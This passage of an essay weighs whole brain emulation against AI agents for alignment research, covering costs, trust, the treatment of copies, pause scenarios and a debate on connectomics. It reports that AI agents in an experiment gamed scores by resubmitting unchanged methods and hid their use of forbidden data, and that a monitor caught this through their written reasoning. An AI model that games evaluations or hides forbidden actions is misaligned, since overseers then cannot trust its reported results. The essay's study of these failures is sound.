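| AI agent | $4, or $22 with experiments | 25,000–50,000 | now |
| Emulation | $8,000–40,000 | about 20 | perhaps the late 2040s, or six months to over a year after AGI |

The number of agents is based on each one needing 8 to 16 H100s. If future models need 100 H100s per agent, the same hardware would still run 4,000 agents.

The agents also did well against people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The comparison was unfair to the humans, who could not revise their ideas after seeing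 results, while the agents tried more than 150 methods for deception alone. But being able to make so many attempts is a real advantage. Running five agents for the full 48 hours cost about $960, so the price of one hour of emulation would pay for about 40 such projects.

Both experiments used problems that a computer can score, and good scores don't always carry over to real systems. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains in the first experiment came from small models and disappeared in a production model. The later experiment came closer to showing gains in a real system. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 found a training method that closed 65% of the safety gap in an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model, compared with 72% for the released version.

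Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. They cite Bowkis and colleagues' warning that automated researchers are more dangerous on problems where people can't reliably judge the answers, because errors could go unnoticed. Anthropic also expects the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If emulated researchers are worth using at all, they are worth using on problems whose answers are hard to judge.

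### Whether people could trust an emulation more

When nobody can check a result, its value depends on the honesty and judgement of whoever produced it. An emulated researcher would start with human values. People also have long experience with human failings such as tiredness, vanity and dishonesty, and have developed ways of dealing with them.

Cole Wyeth argues in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) that an emulation can share its original's goals even when it is more capable. He would not exploit an emulation of himself, and does not think it would scheme against him, even if it ran much faster. He is confident that a typical emulation would care at least a little about its original, and believes that near-perfect agreement between the two is possible for some people but not all. He also suspects that emulation may be the only way to build a smarter agent that shares someone's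 goals, because a person's values may be about as complex as their whole mind.

Wyeth's practical plan is to train a network from scratch to imitate a person, using recordings of the person's brain activity as clues, without needing a brain scan. Developers would give the network increasingly out-of-date recordings during training, so that it has to predict the person's decisions instead of just detecting them. By the definitions used here, the network would begin as a simulation, and Wyeth hopes its internal workings would eventually resemble the person's. He accepts that a network might have to be smarter than a person to predict them well, in which case it could develop goals of its own.

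**An imperfect copy may be unwell.** The memo's author thinks uploading someone could easily produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who opposes emulation research for reasons described below, expects whole parts of the brain's activity to be missing or distorted. In a comment on his own article, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026), he gives the example of a copy that doesn't dread things it should. Such a copy might pass a mathematics test and still be reckless about safety, and its failures would be unfamiliar.

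An accurate copy of the wrong person is also dangerous. One of Wyeth's commenters described a charming chief executive who seemed to place no moral value on other people. Wyeth answered that he would emulate more than ten people, who could enforce norms on each other as people do now. An emulated theorist also requires less trust than someone given power, because the theorist has to report results honestly but does not need control over anything important.

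**A fast emulation's values may diverge from those of the original person.** Another commenter pointed out that people's values change over ten years. An emulation running at 5× would live through ten years in two, and one running at 100× would do so in about five weeks. Wyeth replied that people usually approve of how their values have changed. The commenter thought this was mostly because the person judging the change already has the new values. Operators could keep an early copy and ask it to review the later one's decisions, which would at least check them against the earlier values.

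**AI systems are easier to inspect and test.** According to the memo, developers can see much more of what happens inside language models than inside emulations, and will have spent far more effort on designing and testing them. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a monitoring system read 1,601 records of the AI agents' work and found cheating in 2.4% of them. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, and others hid their use of forbidden data. This supports emulation in that emulated researchers might have cheated less, but it also supports using AI, because the cheating was caught. The monitor succeeded partly because these agents still tend to reveal bad intentions in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

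An emulation is also software, so its operators could record every spike, but the recording would be hard to understand. One of Benson-Tilsen's commenters noted that complete access to the activity inside language models has not produced a theory of how their intelligence works. AI has the advantage here because researchers have practiced on it for years with tools and tests, which they could not do with emulations until some existed.

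Trust also depends on how long a copy lasts. In one scheme, many short-lived copies of trusted people divide up a problem and check each other's work. Benson-Tilsen thinks 30-second copies would fail because they couldn't tell good work from bad quickly enough, so they would either let some very bad ideas through or reject nearly everything. He finds the scheme roughly plausible with copies that last five to ten hours, though it might use 100 or even 10,000 times as much computing as letting people simply do the work. A month would probably be enough. These are guesses, which he suggests improving by asking researchers who solved a problem in six months whether colleagues with good notes from the third month would have finished it in another four and a half months.

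### Consent and the treatment of copies

*Can software suffer?* (2014) reports on Anders Sandberg's paper on the ethics of emulating animal and human brains. If an emulated researcher can suffer, many ways of making the copy cheap or safe become hard to justify. Restarting it every day would erase its experiences, and testing its honesty might require deceiving it repeatedly. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a similar but more general tension, in which developers should avoid creating AI systems that threaten people but also avoid mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration.

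Treating emulated researchers decently would make their work more expensive. If a copy works 40 hours of a 168-hour week and its operators keep it running the rest of the time, each working hour costs 4.2 times as much. Treating it badly could be worse, because it would then have a reason to turn against its operators. Wyeth accepts that an emulation forced to work constantly without reward might try to escape. Even if the original person consented, the copy could change its mind after it wakes up.

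One of Wyeth's critics worried that people would secretly run emulations on private servers and do whatever they liked to them. The critic doubted that governments would protect these emulations for long, because they couldn't threaten to overthrow a government as mistreated citizens can. Wyeth expected people to work hard to prevent such abuse once emulation looked practical.

### If AI development pauses

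Emulations matter most if governments agree to stop developing more powerful AI. According to the memo, they would not be relevant without a pause, because better AI would already be available when they arrived. A pause would give researchers time to build emulations and would keep AI from moving further ahead. It might also free up chips that companies would otherwise use to train new models.

Even so, the gain would be modest on today's hardware. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100s, the world's 40 million H100-equivalents could run 2,000 of them at normal speed, for about $700 billion a year. That would triple a field of 1,000 human researchers, and with λ at 0.5, the research multiple would be 3^0.5, or about 1.7. If the pause lasted two years and the emulations took one year to build, they would add about nine months of research progress. With a tenth of the hardware, they would add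 about one month.

Wyeth suggests that emulated researchers could speed up alignment research by "say, 100x" if the more dangerous AI research stops, but he doesn't calculate this figure. Even a theorist who spends 95% of a project thinking could finish it at most 20 times faster if only the thinking sped up.

The pause would also have to allow emulations while restricting AI. Even then, existing AI researchers would be cheaper wherever people could check their work. One of Wyeth's critics asked what would happen if one company used only emulated people and a competitor built minds that could hold a million items in working memory instead of about seven. Wyeth thought regulation could stop the competitor, or emulations might learn to improve themselves. He doubted a very long pause was possible, because cheaper computing would make it harder and harder to enforce.

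### What $100 million would buy

The memo's author estimates how much good it would do to spend $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives. The calculation has four steps.

The first is the time saved. If AGI is five years away, the whole field's work before then might bring the first emulation forward by one month. An extra $100 million would be about 30% of the field's total spending, so it would account for 0.3 months. The result is similar if AGI is three or ten years away, because with more time the field achieves more but the $100 million is a smaller share of its spending.

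The second step is the chance that those 0.3 months make a difference. They help only if the pause collapses just before the emulations would otherwise have been ready. Let h be the chance per month that the pause collapses, T the months needed to build an emulation, and Δ the months saved. The chance is approximately

hΔ × e^(−hT)

The extra speed is unlikely to matter if h is very small, because the pause lasts long enough without it, or if h is large, because the pause collapses too early for it to help. The chance that it makes the difference is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). With T at 12 months and Δ at 0.3 months, this is 0.9%. The memo uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal.

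The third step in the memo is to estimate the chance that the circumstances are right. The memo gives a 10% chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10% chance that a pause is politically possible, for a combined chance of 1%.

The last step is how much emulations would help in those circumstances. The memo assumes that having them before the pause ends lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying everything gives

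0.003 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.000003

So $100 million would lower the risk by three chances in a million.

The estimate is a product, so an input that is ten times too low makes the answer ten times too low. The table changes one input at a time and then combines the three favourable changes. The alternative values are examples, not estimates.

| Change | Chances in a million |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The pause has the ideal chance of collapsing (0.9% instead of 0.3%) | 9 |
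| The money saves 3 months instead of 0.3 | 30 |
| The right circumstances have a 15% chance instead of 1% | 45 |
| Emulations lower the risk by 1 percentage point instead of 10 | 0.3 |
| The three favourable changes together | 1,350 |

The chance of the right circumstances and the number of months saved matter most, because reasonable people could disagree about each by a factor of ten or more. The memo may underestimate how many months early experiments on living neurons and mice would save. But the 10-point reduction in risk looks generous if emulations add only a few months of research progress.

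The size of the grant matters too. By the memo's figures, $10 million would save 0.15 months, half as much as $100 million would, so each dollar would save five times as much time. The memo's author thinks a $10 million grant might be worthwhile but a $1 billion grant would not be.

This calculation leaves out any harm from the research. The memo's separate guess is that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, even on generous assumptions. If an extra year before AGI would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing a day would raise it by 27 in a million, nine times the benefit. The harm and the benefit would be equal if an extra year lowered the risk by about 0.1 percentage points. Many people who worry about AI would expect a year to lower it by more than that, so by the memo's figures they should expect the money to do more harm than good.

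### Why emulation research might do harm

Benson-Tilsen thinks the harm could be much larger than a day's acceleration. He agrees that a true human emulation would be very valuable. His argument in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* is about what researchers would have to create on the way:

1. They will learn to copy the brain gradually, so they will have many partial emulations before a complete one. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.
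2. Some partial emulations will contain part of what makes human brains intelligent without what makes people humane.
3. AI developers are better than emulation researchers at turning such parts into powerful systems, and will use them.
4. This brings dangerous AI closer, and the emulation project may never finish.

He concludes that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad. A project is much more likely to end up in that range than to succeed.

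Using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology makes this worse. Training a model until it works well is easier than training it to work like a human brain. The result might behave like a person for 30 seconds and then become less human as it learns. Developers would also have shown others how to turn a partial emulation into a more capable AI.

Benson-Tilsen considers ways around the problem and finds none convincing. A secret project would probably not stay secret for the many years it would need. A frozen emulation would avoid copying the brain's learning methods, but he thinks it would be little more useful than a language model. He also points to Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where a neuroscientist has described wanting to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Such a company would be eager to use emulation researchers' findings.

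There is a little evidence that brain wiring can help with machine learning, such as the network that Cho, Kang and Kim built from fly wiring. But they didn't show that it could compete with the best ordinary AI, and Benson-Tilsen says that few ideas seem to have passed from neuroscience to AI so far. He thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced enough yet. *Digital people could make AI safer* is also sceptical that neuroscience would lead to more human-like AI, and suggests that neuroscience might bring useful brain–computer interfaces long before emulation. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* lists the risk that the technology could help people build less safe AI, but also the benefit that emulations of simple animals would come first and give society some warning.

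In the comments, one critic argued that AI companies are making rapid progress without help from brains, so partial emulations would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen replied that this undermines the case for emulation too. If an emulated person could do something decisive that AI can't, the project must have put a new ability into a computer, where AI developers could take it. This is a good reply to people who hope an emulation would improve itself into a superintelligence, but it is weaker against the plan to emulate alignment researchers, because their main advantage would be trustworthiness, which AI developers can't easily extract from a partial copy.

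The critic also thought that the worry would disappear if governments banned AI research. But emulations would be most useful during a ban, and Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation research could also do the most damage then, because it would continue to uncover methods for building AI after AI research had stopped.

### Byrnes's case for mapping the brain anyway

Steven Byrnes agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a true human emulation, and he explains his doubts about uploading in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. But he strongly supports connectomics, and he argues in his comments on Benson-Tilsen's article that maps of the brain's wiring would help alignment much more than they would help anyone build AI.

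His argument depends on dividing the brain into two parts. He thinks the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning algorithm, which would be dangerous to copy. A wiring map shows what the cortex has already learned, but little about how it learns. Researchers have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, and he expects a whole-brain map to add little to what they know.

The other part, which Byrnes calls the Steering Subsystem, contains the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and compassion. It includes the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain. He describes it as a tangle of a few thousand groups of neurons, each with its own job. Researchers carefully work out about ten of these groups a year, and at that rate the rest would take centuries. A connectome would show which groups to study first, though it would not explain what each one does.

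Byrnes hopes this would help people design the goals of a future AI. Someone who builds an AI that learns like a brain will also have to decide what it finds rewarding. Developers can make such a system work without knowing how compassion arises in people, so he doesn't expect anyone to find out without a special effort.

Benson-Tilsen is more sympathetic to connectomics than to emulation but doubts that it would help alignment much. He thinks research that avoids the core of how intelligence works is safe for that reason, but probably also fails to explain what controls the behaviour of a very intelligent mind. He also thinks that publishing a connectome would make partial emulations easier to build.

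Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree most about how much delay to give up for progress on alignment. Benson-Tilsen would not shorten a 30-year pause to 28 years for an extra 0.1% chance of solving alignment within ten years, though he calls these numbers illustrative. Byrnes thinks a pause that long is very unlikely and that the chance of connectomics speeding up AI is small enough to accept. He hopes for a basic human connectome by about 2040 or 2050, so his plan could also come too late. But it doesn't require a working emulation or 20,000 chips to run one, and maps of smaller brains might already be useful.
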